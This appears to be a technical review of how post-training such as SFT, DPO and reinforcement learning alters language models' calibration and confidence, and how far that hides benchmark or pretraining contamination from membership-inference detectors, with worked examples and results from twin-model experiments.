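The best-known evidence on calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability GPT-4 gave each option with how often that option was right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made it significantly less so. On a separate set of exams, the base and RLHF models did equally well on multiple-choice questions, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the worse calibration.

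*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from the same line to find which training stage harms calibration: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The proposed reason is that DPO's margin-based loss, unlike the loss used in pretraining and SFT, is not "proper". A proper loss is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. For example, if 70% of the training answers to a question are A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%.

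Calibration errors after post-training can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 25.2% on medical exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO, and 21.2% for GPT-4o. A correction based on the confidence of pretrained models cut these to 5.4% and 7.0%. The correction worked better when the pretrained model was better calibrated.

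ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but Jin and colleagues also examined the probabilities themselves. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct answers higher average log-probabilities than its incorrect ones. Afterwards, both averages were higher and closer together. The effect grew when Jin and colleagues rewarded low entropy during training and shrank when they rewarded high entropy, which suggests that the overconfidence and the entropy collapse are connected.

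By contrast, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions at every size and on all three confidence measures. They were also better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Post-training recipes and tests differ, so it is too strong to say that RLHF ruins calibration in general.

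The chat format may cause some of the miscalibration seen in instruction-tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested these models only in that format, so they could not tell whether the model or the format was responsible. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. An auditor who compares a base model with its chat version should therefore use the same format for both models, or at least try both formats.

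### How DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer

The exact solution to the RLHF objective never lowers the probability of the answer with the highest reward. But DPO often lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers even as its loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

DPO can make a model less likely to give the preferred reply, even in a very simple setting. In one experiment, each run used a single prompt asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained the model to prefer one one-word reply over another. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Across all runs with the three models tested, the drop was at least 0.21.

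When one token loses probability, other tokens gain it. In that example, much of it went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front, which are separate tokens. A person reading the reply would hardly notice, but an auditor scoring the exact token "Yes" would see its probability fall sharply. In other cases, the probability went to a word with a different meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

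Razin and colleagues trace this to how models compute probabilities. A model summarises the text so far as a vector h, and each token z in its vocabulary has a vector W_z. The model scores each token by the product W_z · h and turns the scores into probabilities. To widen the margin between the preferred token y⁺ and the rejected token y⁻, training moves h in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻. If W_y⁺ and W_y⁻ are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and a third token's vector may match the remaining direction better than W_y⁺ does.

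For example, suppose the preferred token has the vector (3, 1), the rejected token (3, 0) and a third token (0, 2). Moving h by the difference between the first two, (0, 1), raises the preferred token's score by 1, leaves the rejected token's score unchanged and raises the third token's score by 2. If their probabilities were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, they become 0.31, 0.02 and 0.67. The log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected tokens grows by 1, which is what DPO trains for, but both tokens become less likely. Entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.72 nats, so the model is more certain overall even though it assigns less probability to the text it trained on.

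For longer answers, Razin and colleagues found that displacement is strongest when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly. This could easily apply to two worked solutions to the same maths problem that differ in one step. When the researchers used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations largely prevented this.

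### Where predictions do become less peaked

The idea that post-training smooths a model's confidence has some support. *LightReasoner* (2025) notes that entropy can rise when training rewards answers to which the model gave low probability. It can also rise when training penalises answers to which the model gave high probability. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that learning from successful samples lowers entropy and learning from failures raises it. A run with many confident mistakes could therefore flatten the model's predictions, at least for a while.

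Small changes to the algorithm can also reverse the trend. GRPO limits how far an update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% in either direction, so a useful token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only about 0.012. Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% without changing the lower one. This let the probabilities of unlikely but useful tokens rise more in each update, and entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. An auditor who knows only that a model went through reinforcement learning can't be sure whether its entropy rose or fell.

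Models may also become less consistent across wordings of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2's base and chat versions on paraphrases and finds that wording accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Such a model could assign high probability to $18 for one wording of the ducks question and to $20 for another. Its answers would look uncertain when pooled across wordings, even though its confidence was high for each one.

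For given text, the strongest evidence for smoothing is that some texts become less likely. This happens to preferred answers under DPO, and the loss on reference solutions can rise under RLVR. It may also happen to ordinary web text. In an example from Lambert, a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued a sentence about who was US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then produced what read like scraps of web pages. Preference training discourages such output, and could make similar text less likely even where the model had seen it in pretraining.

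But a text can become less likely even as the model's predictions become more peaked, because sharper predictions lower the text's probability wherever its next word differs from the one the model now rates most likely. Jin and colleagues measured entropy on the prompts, which the model did not write, as well as on its answers. In that run, entropy fell on both, and it fell further on maths prompts like those in training than on coding and instruction-following prompts.

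Post-training makes next-token predictions more peaked in most of the measurements, so "smoothing" is not an accurate general description of its effect. There is better evidence that it makes the model's confidence more uniform across answers. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers ended up higher and closer together because the model had become highly confident in nearly all of them.

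## When a change in confidence hides membership and when it does not

A change in confidence hides membership when it makes the membership gap small compared with how much scores vary from text to text.

### The gap and the spread

Suppose the scores of members and of non-members each follow a normal distribution. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's score is then normal too. Its mean is the membership gap and its variance is the sum of the two variances. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

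AUC = Φ(gap / √(σ_m² + σ_n²)),

where σ_m and σ_n are the standard deviations of the two groups and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The overall level of the scores does not appear in the formula.

A model might give members an average log-likelihood of −2.0 and non-members −2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. Dividing the gap of 0.3 by the denominator of 0.57 gives 0.53, so the AUC is Φ(0.53), or 0.70. The table shows the calculated effect of four possible changes. The last column uses a threshold reset in each row so that 1% of non-members exceed it.

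| Change | Members' average | Non-members' average | Standard deviation | AUC | Members above −2.15 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 65% | 6% |
| Both groups fall by 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 19% | 6% |
| Gap shrinks to 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 45% | 2% |
| Spread doubles | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 57% | 3% |
| All scores times 1.5 | −3.0 | −3.45 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 8% | 6% |

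If all member and non-member scores fall by 0.5, the model has become less confident about everything, but the ranking of texts is unchanged. Multiplying every score by 1.5 also preserves the ranking, because the gap between the two groups and the spread within them grow by the same factor. Uniform smoothing therefore does not by itself defeat a detector that ranks texts. To hide membership, post-training has to affect members and non-members differently, or add variation unrelated to membership.

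Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, isolate the first of these effects with a difference-in-differences, which is the average change in members' scores minus the average change in non-members' scores. It is 0 when both groups' scores fall by 0.5, and −0.2 when only the members' scores fall, as in the third row. An auditor needs the spread of the scores as well as the averages, because this measure does not always track the AUC. It is also 0 when the spread doubles, although the AUC drops to 0.60, and it is +0.15 when all scores are multiplied by 1.5, although the AUC stays the same.

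Dai and colleagues also measured a shift similar to the one in the second row. They trained Qwen2-7B with RLVR on a set of prompts that included 64 problems from MATH-500, a maths benchmark, and held out 64 others. After 20 steps, the loss on the reference solutions had risen by 0.56 nats for members and by within 0.01 of that for non-members. This shows that reinforcement learning can move both groups together, but not that an existing gap would survive, because there was no gap before training. The loss detector's AUC was 0.49 both before and after.

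Banaei and colleagues added documents once each to the mid-training data of OLMo 2 1B, held out a matched partner for each, and used a twin model trained on neither as the reference. Training raised the log-likelihood of Stack Exchange posts by 0.025 nats per token and of arXiv papers by 0.023, relative to their partners. The AUC for detecting the added documents was 0.96 for the posts but 0.72 for the papers, whose scores varied much more.

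The results after post-training show why the average gap alone can mislead. SFT cut the gap from 0.0221 to 0.0155 nats, but it also made the differences between partners less variable, so the AUC fell only from 0.767 to 0.731. DPO brought the gap back up to 0.0199, but it also raised the standard deviation of those differences from 0.0239 to 0.0343, and the AUC fell further, to 0.708. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the differences and applying Φ gives 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72, which are within about 0.01 of the measured AUCs.

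There is also a theoretical reason to expect both effects at once. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model that is only a weighted average: α times the mean of a large pretraining set plus (1 − α) times the mean of a small fine-tuning set. Lowering α weakens the trace of each pretraining item and usually adds noise, because the mean of a small set is less precise. In one example, the most accurate α was 0.77 and the AUC for pretraining items was 0.96. When the two datasets were twice as far apart, the most accurate α was 0.51 and the AUC was 0.78. By this reasoning, post-training hides membership more when its data are less like the pretraining data, but language models don't combine datasets by simple averaging.

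### Fixed thresholds

To classify a single text, an auditor has to choose a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the level of the scores. In the example, −2.15 lies halfway between the two averages. On the base model, 65% of members and 35% of non-members score above it. After both groups' scores fall by 0.5, only 19% of members and 5% of non-members do. An auditor who kept the base model's threshold would conclude that most of the evidence had disappeared, but lowering the threshold to −2.65 restores the original percentages.

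Research papers often avoid this problem by reporting AUC. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Min-K%, notes that it doesn't need a threshold because it uses AUC. In a real audit, the safest way to set the threshold is to score known non-members with the same post-trained model and base it on their scores.

The non-members also have to be the same kind of text as the members, because a shift can be the same for all texts of one kind but differ between kinds. Suppose half of the texts in the example are code and lose 0.5, while the other half are web pages and lose nothing. The AUC is still 0.70 within each half but 0.67 for the whole collection.

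Banaei and colleagues measured such shifts after mid-training. Held-out arXiv papers scored 0.042 nats per token higher under a model trained on other arXiv papers than under a matched model that had not been, which is more than the 0.023 a paper gained from being in the training data itself. For held-out Stack Exchange posts, the shift was under 0.007. When all sources shared one threshold, high-scoring arXiv non-members determined the cutoff, and the reference detector identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With a separate threshold for each source, it identified 16.5% of members overall and 52% of the Stack Exchange members.

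Banaei and colleagues tested 13 held-out arXiv papers as a collection against Stack Exchange non-members and wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Post-training that changed a model's confidence by different amounts on maths, code and conversation could cause the same kind of error.

### Why a temperature change is only roughly a rescaling

The most literal form of smoothing is a higher temperature. A model at temperature T divides its token scores by T before turning them into probabilities, which changes each log-probability to

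log p′ = (1/T) log p − log Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

The first term is a pure rescaling. The second depends on all the probabilities at a given position, so it differs between positions.

An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how raising the temperature can reverse the ranking of a member and a non-member. Suppose the member is a single token with probability 0.50, and its two alternatives have 0.25 each. The non-member is a token with probability 0.48, and its alternatives have 0.51 and 0.01. At temperature T = 2, each probability becomes its square root divided by the sum of the three square roots. The member's probability falls to 0.41 and the non-member's to 0.46, so the non-member now ranks higher. The member loses more because it had two plausible alternatives, which both gained probability, while the non-member had only one.

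Over hundreds of tokens such differences partly cancel, and a change of temperature acts much like a rescaling plus a shift. An auditor with open weights could also reverse the change by multiplying the token scores by the temperature T, which recovers the original probabilities exactly. If post-training only changed the temperature, it could not hide anything from that auditor. Real post-training is less uniform. In the run that Jin and colleagues examined, entropy fell further on maths prompts than on coding prompts.

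### How each detector responds

A fall of 0.5 in every log-likelihood multiplies every perplexity by 1.65. A typical member's perplexity rises from 7.4 to 12.2 and a typical non-member's from 10.0 to 16.4, so their order stays the same.

Zlib, the best of the simple detectors in the tests by Shi and colleagues, is more sensitive to a shift because it divides the log-likelihood by the compressed size. Suppose a member has a log-likelihood of −2.0 and compresses to 200 bytes, and a non-member has −2.3 and compresses to 225. Their scores are −0.0100 and −0.0102, so the member correctly ranks higher. If both log-likelihoods fall by 0.5, the scores become −0.0125 and −0.0124, and the non-member ranks higher. Multiplying both log-likelihoods by the same positive factor would not have changed the order.

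Min-K% can fail when post-training makes a few tokens unlikely in every text, for instance those in a phrase that no assistant would use. In the earlier ten-token example, with K = 20, the member scored −1.41 and the non-member −3.45. If the probability of the first two tokens in both texts falls to 0.01, they become the two least likely tokens in each, and both texts score −4.61. The score no longer includes the tokens that distinguished the member from the non-member. With K = 40 it would include them again, and the scores would be −3.01 and −4.03. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* uses K = 20, selected from a small sweep on a LLaMA base model, and a value that suits a base model may not suit its chat version.

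A text's Min-K%++ score can change even when the text's probability does not. Suppose the actual next token has probability 0.2 and two alternatives have 0.4 each. The actual token's standardised value is −2.00. If post-training moves the alternatives to 0.79 and 0.01, the actual token still has probability 0.2, but the standard deviation of the log-probabilities rises from 0.28 to 0.68. The token's standardised value rises to −1.54, which makes the text look more like a member.

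Banaei and colleagues also tested a simpler score, "surprise", which subtracts the mean log-probability but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In this example it falls from −0.55 to −1.06, so the same text looks less like a member. The same sharpening can therefore move two closely related scores in opposite directions.

It is unclear from the measurements how much this matters. Banaei and colleagues found an AUC of 0.566 for surprise, 0.559 for Min-K%++ and 0.527 for Min-K% before post-training, on documents matched for difficulty. Shi and colleagues found that Min-K%++ performed much worse than Min-K% on instruction-tuned models, but Banaei and colleagues point out that the texts in that study were not matched for difficulty. The studies also differ in post-training, and neither separates these two possible explanations for the reversed ranking.

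If only the target has gone through post-training, a reference detector's score also contains whatever post-training did to that text:

LL(x; M_post) − LL(x; M_ref) = [LL(x; M_post) − LL(x; M_base)] + [LL(x; M_base) − LL(x; M_ref)].

Suppose the second bracket averages 0.3 for members and 0 for non-members, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The AUC would be 0.98. If post-training changes the model's confidence in each text by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 that is unrelated to membership, the average gap stays the same, but the total standard deviation rises to 0.32 and the AUC falls to 0.75, so most of the benefit of the reference is lost.

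Banaei and colleagues avoided this by giving the twin the same post-training as the target, so most of the change in confidence cancels out. Few auditors can do that. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* used one outside reasoning model as a fixed reference before and after reinforcement learning, which is closer to what an auditor would have.

A reference model works less well when it has missed some of the target model's training. For mid-training, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.60 when the reference was the checkpoint from just before that stage, and 0.75 when it was a model that had gone through the same stage with the data in a different order. For the same reason, a base model is likely to be a poor reference for its own chat version.

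### Scoring raw text in a chat-trained model

Chat models learn from text with special markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. An auditor can score the ducks question and its solution as plain text or put them into this format first. The choice affects both the level of the scores and the gap.

Leaving out the markers may make the first few tokens very unlikely. If this lowers a text's total log-likelihood by 6 nats, the average falls by 0.3 nats per token on a 20-token question but only 0.03 on a 200-token solution, so the scores spread out more when texts differ in length. In the worked example, if half the texts had 20 tokens and half had 200, the AUC would fall only slightly, from 0.70 to about 0.69.

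Losing the gap itself would be more serious. The natural format for scoring an item is the one it would have had in training, which is plain text for pretraining and chat format for SFT. Banaei and colleagues scored raw text at every stage, which suits documents from mid-training and keeps the stages comparable. For items that leaked through SFT, scoring raw text also tests whether the model's memory of them carries over to another format.

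Banaei and colleagues measured a similar carry-over by training on text derived from the LaTeX source of scientific papers and then scoring text extracted from the PDFs. The gap between members and non-members was 35% as large on the PDF text as on the LaTeX text, with a wide confidence interval from 10% to 53%. Shrinking the gap to 35% of its size in the worked example would reduce the AUC from 0.70 to 0.57. Chat markers alter a text less than PDF extraction does, so this is at most a rough guide.

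The same experiment shows that a difference in format can create false evidence of membership. At first, the members were in LaTeX form and the non-members in PDF form, and scores from the twin model, which had trained on neither group, separated them with an AUC of 0.84. Scoring both groups in the same form removed the difference. An auditor who puts suspected benchmark questions in chat format but leaves the comparison texts raw would make the same mistake.

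### Scoring the model's own answer

The detector described so far scores a given text, such as a benchmark's reference solution. Some auditors instead ask the model the question and score its response. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* does this because most of its benchmarks have only questions and final answers, and developers rarely release the reasoning they trained on. For each question, the auditor samples eight responses and averages their scores.

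After contaminated SFT, the loss detector's AUC depended heavily on which tokens were scored. It was 0.52 on the question alone, 0.66 on the question and response together, and 0.75 on the response alone. The near-chance result on the question is consistent with prompt masking in SFT, which excludes the question tokens from the training loss. Including the question in the average dilutes the evidence in the response.

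But scores on generated responses depend directly on the model's entropy. When a model samples at temperature 1, the expected log-probability of the next token is exactly the negative of the entropy. At other temperatures, the match is only approximate. When reinforcement learning lowers entropy, the average log-likelihood of the model's own answers must therefore rise, but the log-likelihood of a fixed text can rise or fall. In the earlier example, preference training made "Let's" the dominant opening. This raised the expected score of a generated first word and lowered the score of "She" at the start of a reference solution.

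Lower entropy does not necessarily hide membership. If members' scores averaged −0.3 and non-members' −0.5, and training divided every score by ten, the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02 but the AUC would stay the same. In the experiments, the AUC fell after GRPO, so training did not simply rescale the scores. The paper attributes the convergence of the two groups to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

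Saturation can also erase the ranking. Log-probabilities cannot exceed 0, so once a model is almost certain of every token in both groups, the differences can become too small to record. The paper's results for Max-K%, which averages the most likely tokens, suggest that this happened. For a contaminated Llama 3.1 8B model, Max-K%'s AUC fell from 0.92 to exactly 0.50 on AIME 2025 and from 0.89 to exactly 0.50 on AIME 2024. Each set has 15 members and 15 non-members, which makes 225 pairs, and an odd number of pairs can split evenly only if some scores are tied. Widespread ties would occur if the most likely tokens all had a recorded probability of 1.

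A reference solution that the model did not write usually still contains tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so its scores can differ more. Evidence of membership may therefore remain in the likelihood of a given text even when it has disappeared from generated responses.

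## Contamination in pretraining: what remains after instruction tuning and RLHF

The most direct way to test whether post-training hides earlier contamination is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they saw certain texts, then give both the same post-training. Banaei and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 1B. They added the texts during mid-training, so all post-training came afterwards, as it would for a benchmark that leaked into pretraining data.

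### The twin experiment

The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and then mid-trained it on 50 billion more. It released the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, the mid-training data, and the random seed that sets the order of that data. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat the official mid-training stage with the same data in the same order, except where they chose to change it.

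The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training. One document from each pair, chosen at random, replaced some of the original text in the training data. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of all tokens. The comparison model was the institute's own released model, which had trained on the original text in those places.

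The coin flip avoids the problem that spoiled WikiMIA, because members and non-members can't differ systematically in date, topic or style. Banaei and colleagues also checked the supposedly new documents against the model's earlier training data and replaced any that shared 40 or more consecutive words with it.

Their main results come from 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and one of them was added to the training data once. For each document, they subtracted its log-likelihood under the twin from its log-likelihood under the retrained model, then compared the differences within each pair. If the inserted document scored −2.40 under the retrained model and −2.45 under the twin, it gained 0.05. If its held-out partner gained 0.03 because the retrained model had improved on that kind of text in general, the effect of training on the document itself is 0.02.

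### The trace of one exposure

The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the effect varied a lot (standard deviation 0.0309), so one document's gain is weak evidence of whether the model trained on it. With the twin as reference, the AUC was 0.767, and a single threshold for all documents caught 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false-positive rate. If one in 20 suspected documents had been in the training data, only 17% of the flagged ones would be training documents.

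Banaei and colleagues improved detection slightly by dividing each document's average difference from the twin by its estimated standard error, which gave more weight to differences that were consistent across many tokens. This raised the share of members detected from 3.8% to 8.8%, though the AUC hardly changed.

Testing a collection is much easier. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect real exposure 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. When they drew 20 members and 20 non-members at random, the members had the higher average score in 99% of draws. These results depend on having a good reference. If the reference is another official run that used the same data in a different order, the auditor would need 14 pairs. If it is the checkpoint from just before mid-training, which is what most auditors could get, the auditor would need 87.

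The trace grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. arXiv papers included twice gained 0.040 nats per token relative to their partners, those included eight times gained 0.159, and those included 32 times gained 0.726. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reference detector caught 6% of papers with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The rates for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level and one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold. Still, a benchmark question that dozens of websites have copied should be far easier to detect than a document the model saw once.

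Further training on other data weakens the trace. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 points during mid-training and found that its effect stayed near zero until the model trained on it, then jumped and declined. For documents from the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, the effect peaked at 0.084 nats per token, and 21% of that remained at the end. For documents from after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.022, and 82% remained. Later documents had lower peaks because the learning rate falls steadily to zero during mid-training, so they change the model less. Both groups ended with an effect of about 0.018, so someone who looked only at the final model might conclude that it had forgotten nothing.

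### What SFT, DPO and RLVR removed

Banaei and colleagues then post-trained both models with the official recipe, using the same data, order and seeds. The recipe consisted of SFT on about 860,000 examples, DPO on about 370,000 pairs of answers and two stages of RLVR. The last row of the table corresponds to the released OLMo 2 1B Instruct.

| Last stage completed | Average effect (nats per token) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
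|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| First RLVR stage | 0.0196 | 0.700 | 5.1% |
| Second RLVR stage | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

After the full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained, along with 74% of the AUC's advantage over chance (0.197 of the original 0.267). SFT and DPO caused most of the fall in AUC, and RLVR lowered it by only another 0.01. Testing a collection would still be practical, since the approximate number of pairs needed rises from 13 before post-training to about 21 afterwards.

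Post-training also changed which documents showed evidence of contamination. Across pairs, the effect after mid-training correlated at 0.59 with the effect after SFT, but only at 0.32 with the effect after RLVR. A document with a clear effect in the base model may therefore not show one in the assistant, even though the average effect barely changed.

The loss of AUC also depended heavily on the kind of text:

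| Documents | After mid-training | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.962 | 0.752 | 0.745 |
| Wikipedia pages absent from the earlier data | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.718 |
| Edited copies of Wikipedia pages in the earlier data | 0.950 | 0.754 | 0.739 |
| arXiv papers | 0.718 | 0.744 | 0.737 |

After post-training, detection of Stack Exchange posts lost nearly half of its advantage over chance, while arXiv papers became slightly easier to detect. Benchmark questions are short and often follow a fixed pattern, so they are probably more like the posts than the papers. If so, post-training could make a single exposure to a benchmark question harder to detect than the overall figure of 74% suggests.

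Repeated exposure seems to offset this. When Banaei and colleagues included documents with several copies and pages the model already knew, the share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7.3% before post-training to 9.1% after. They attribute the rise to the documents with several copies, whose effects were already large and became less variable.

Post-training removed much less of the average effect than further mid-training did. The documents inserted earliest had lost about four-fifths of their peak effect by the end of mid-training, and post-training then removed about a ninth of the average effect that was left. One likely reason is that post-training made smaller updates. The learning rate started at 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in mid-training, but peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO, and was 5 × 10⁻⁷ in RLVR. Much longer or more aggressive reinforcement learning might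 remove more.

### How far the twin result carries

The most important limitation is that the reference is a twin model with the same post-training, which few auditors could build. The experiment also doesn't show that post-training hid contamination from detectors that use no reference, because those detectors already performed close to chance before post-training.

The recipe also didn't include RLHF in the strict sense. It used DPO for preference training, and its reinforcement learning used automatic checkers instead of a reward model trained on human judgements. Banaei and colleagues scored all documents as raw text without a chat template, and they describe the post-training comparison as exploratory, meaning they had not planned it before the experiment.

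Larger models may keep more evidence of contamination than a model with 1 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues found leaked GSM8K questions much easier to detect in the larger OLMo 2 models, even after full post-training. For text introduced during SFT, *WildTrace* (2026) reports a pattern similar to that in the twin experiment, with later DPO and reinforcement learning weakening the evidence but leaving most of it detectable.

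### A detector that reads the model's continuations

Other researchers have found that detectors do worse on instruction-tuned models than on their base versions. *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs* (Hu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, VeilProbe, designed for models that return only text. The auditor gives the model a passage with no instructions and collects several continuations, then does the same with a version of the passage in which synonyms replace the most influential words. The auditor next trains a small model to predict the continuations from the passages and uses its internal states as the features of each passage. A classifier trained on a few dozen texts, each known to be in or out of the pretraining data, then predicts from these features whether a new passage was in that data.

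In *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran VeilProbe on Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version with the same book passages and settings. The AUC fell from 0.936 on the base model to 0.888 on the instruction-tuned one. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of members detected fell from 68.2% to 53.6%, or about 140 fewer of the 950 members in the test.

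VeilProbe lost proportionally less AUC than the reference detector did in the twin experiment, keeping 89% of its advantage over chance compared with 74%. For an auditor who wants to make an accusation, the large drop at the strict threshold is a bigger problem than the loss of AUC.

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to non-members that score too high. Given a page from a novel, a base model usually continues the text, while an instruction-tuned model may summarise or comment on it. This changes VeilProbe's features and pushes some non-members over the threshold.

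The CalibDCD correction starts with non-members, texts that the model is known not to have trained on. The auditor gives the model each text in ten altered forms, for example with "Answer:" or "Summary:" in front, or with a small change to the chat markers, and keeps the three forms that raise the detector's scores the most, since any rise for a non-member is a mistake. The auditor then looks for directions in the feature space along which the features moved in all three forms as the scores rose, and shrinks every text's features along those directions. If the shared direction is the first coordinate and the correction strength is 0.9, features of (0.8, 0.5) become (0.08, 0.5). Finally, the auditor picks the correction that lowers the non-members' scores the most and retrains the classifier on the corrected features.

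On the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the correction raised VeilProbe's AUC from 0.888 to 0.917 and its detection rate from 53.6% to 68.6%, about the same rate as on the base model. Yang and colleagues tested the correction with two detectors on three post-trained models and four collections of text, and both measures improved in all 24 combinations. The average gains were 2.1 percentage points in AUC and 7.0 in the detection rate. They also selected 201 non-members that the original detectors had wrongly flagged, and the correction cleared 90 of them.

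These gains may be somewhat overstated. Yang and colleagues used about half of the known non-members to choose the correction and kept them in the test set. Since the method picks the correction that lowers those texts' scores the most, it could do less well on new non-members.

Yang and colleagues caution that the shifts they correct may come from artefacts in the datasets, the way the model generates text or the feature extractor, and not only from post-training. Their method changes the prompt and assumes that the resulting shifts resemble those from post-training, without ever comparing a model with its base version. Applying the correction to base models would be a useful check, because a similar gain there would suggest that the correction mostly fixes some other weakness of the detector.

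### Base and aligned versions under likelihood-based detectors

*MIA-Tuner* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on six base models and their aligned versions, which had instruction tuning or RLHF. All the existing detectors it tested did worse on the aligned versions. The table shows the average AUCs for the five detectors described earlier that were run on all six models.

| Detector | Base models | Aligned models |
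|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.612 |
| Zlib | 0.660 | 0.632 |
| Min-K% | 0.675 | 0.633 |
| Neighbour | 0.625 | 0.602 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.775 | 0.596 |

Four of the five detectors lost between 0.02 and 0.04. Min-K%++ lost 0.18 and went from best to worst. Its sensitivity to changes in entropy may explain this drop and its poor results in OLMo-Detect, which scored only post-trained models. But part of the drop may come from the choice of K, since Fu and colleagues found that the best value varied widely between models, especially aligned ones.

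Fu and colleagues suggest that alignment makes models forget their pretraining data, which makes members and non-members harder to tell apart. Their comparison can't establish this because, as in WikiMIA, the members and non-members come from different periods. The members are Wikipedia pages created before 2017, and the non-members describe events after March 2024. If alignment reduces the difference in how well a model predicts older and newer texts, the AUC will fall even if the model hasn't forgotten any of the pages.

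The same weakness affects their own detector, MIA-Tuner. It trains vectors that go in front of the text and prompt an aligned model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the text was in its pretraining data. Its average AUC was 0.971 on aligned models and 0.980 on base models, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it "reactivates the faded memorization signals". But the members in its training examples describe older events than the non-members, so the model could learn to answer based on date instead of membership. Das and colleagues had already shown that word choice alone separates most of the original WikiMIA's members from its non-members.

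### Contamination that returns in the scores

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim studied benchmark scores instead of likelihoods. They took four small base models, two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and continued each model's pretraining in two separate runs on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and maths. In one run, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. The copies used the same prompt format as the later evaluation.

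Right after training on the test questions, the contaminated version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored well above the clean version. The gap closed as training continued on other data, and by the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated models had no consistent advantage on either benchmark. Comparing scores at that point would have suggested that the leak no longer mattered.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained the models on the benchmarks' official training problems, which do not include the test questions, using either SFT or GRPO. The contaminated models regained their lead, by more than 2 percentage points in every reported comparison except Qwen2.5-0.5B after SFT on GSM8K, and by 4 points at most. They describe the leaked information as still present in the models but hidden.

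Most of these gaps are too small to be convincing individually. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the formula Kocyigit and Yildirim use for their 95% intervals gives a margin of more than 3 points for accuracies between 30% and 70%. The real margin may be narrower, because the formula treats the two models' scores as independent although both models answered the same questions. But the formula also leaves out variation between training runs with different random seeds. The better evidence is that the gap reappeared in nearly all the comparisons, across two model families and two kinds of task.

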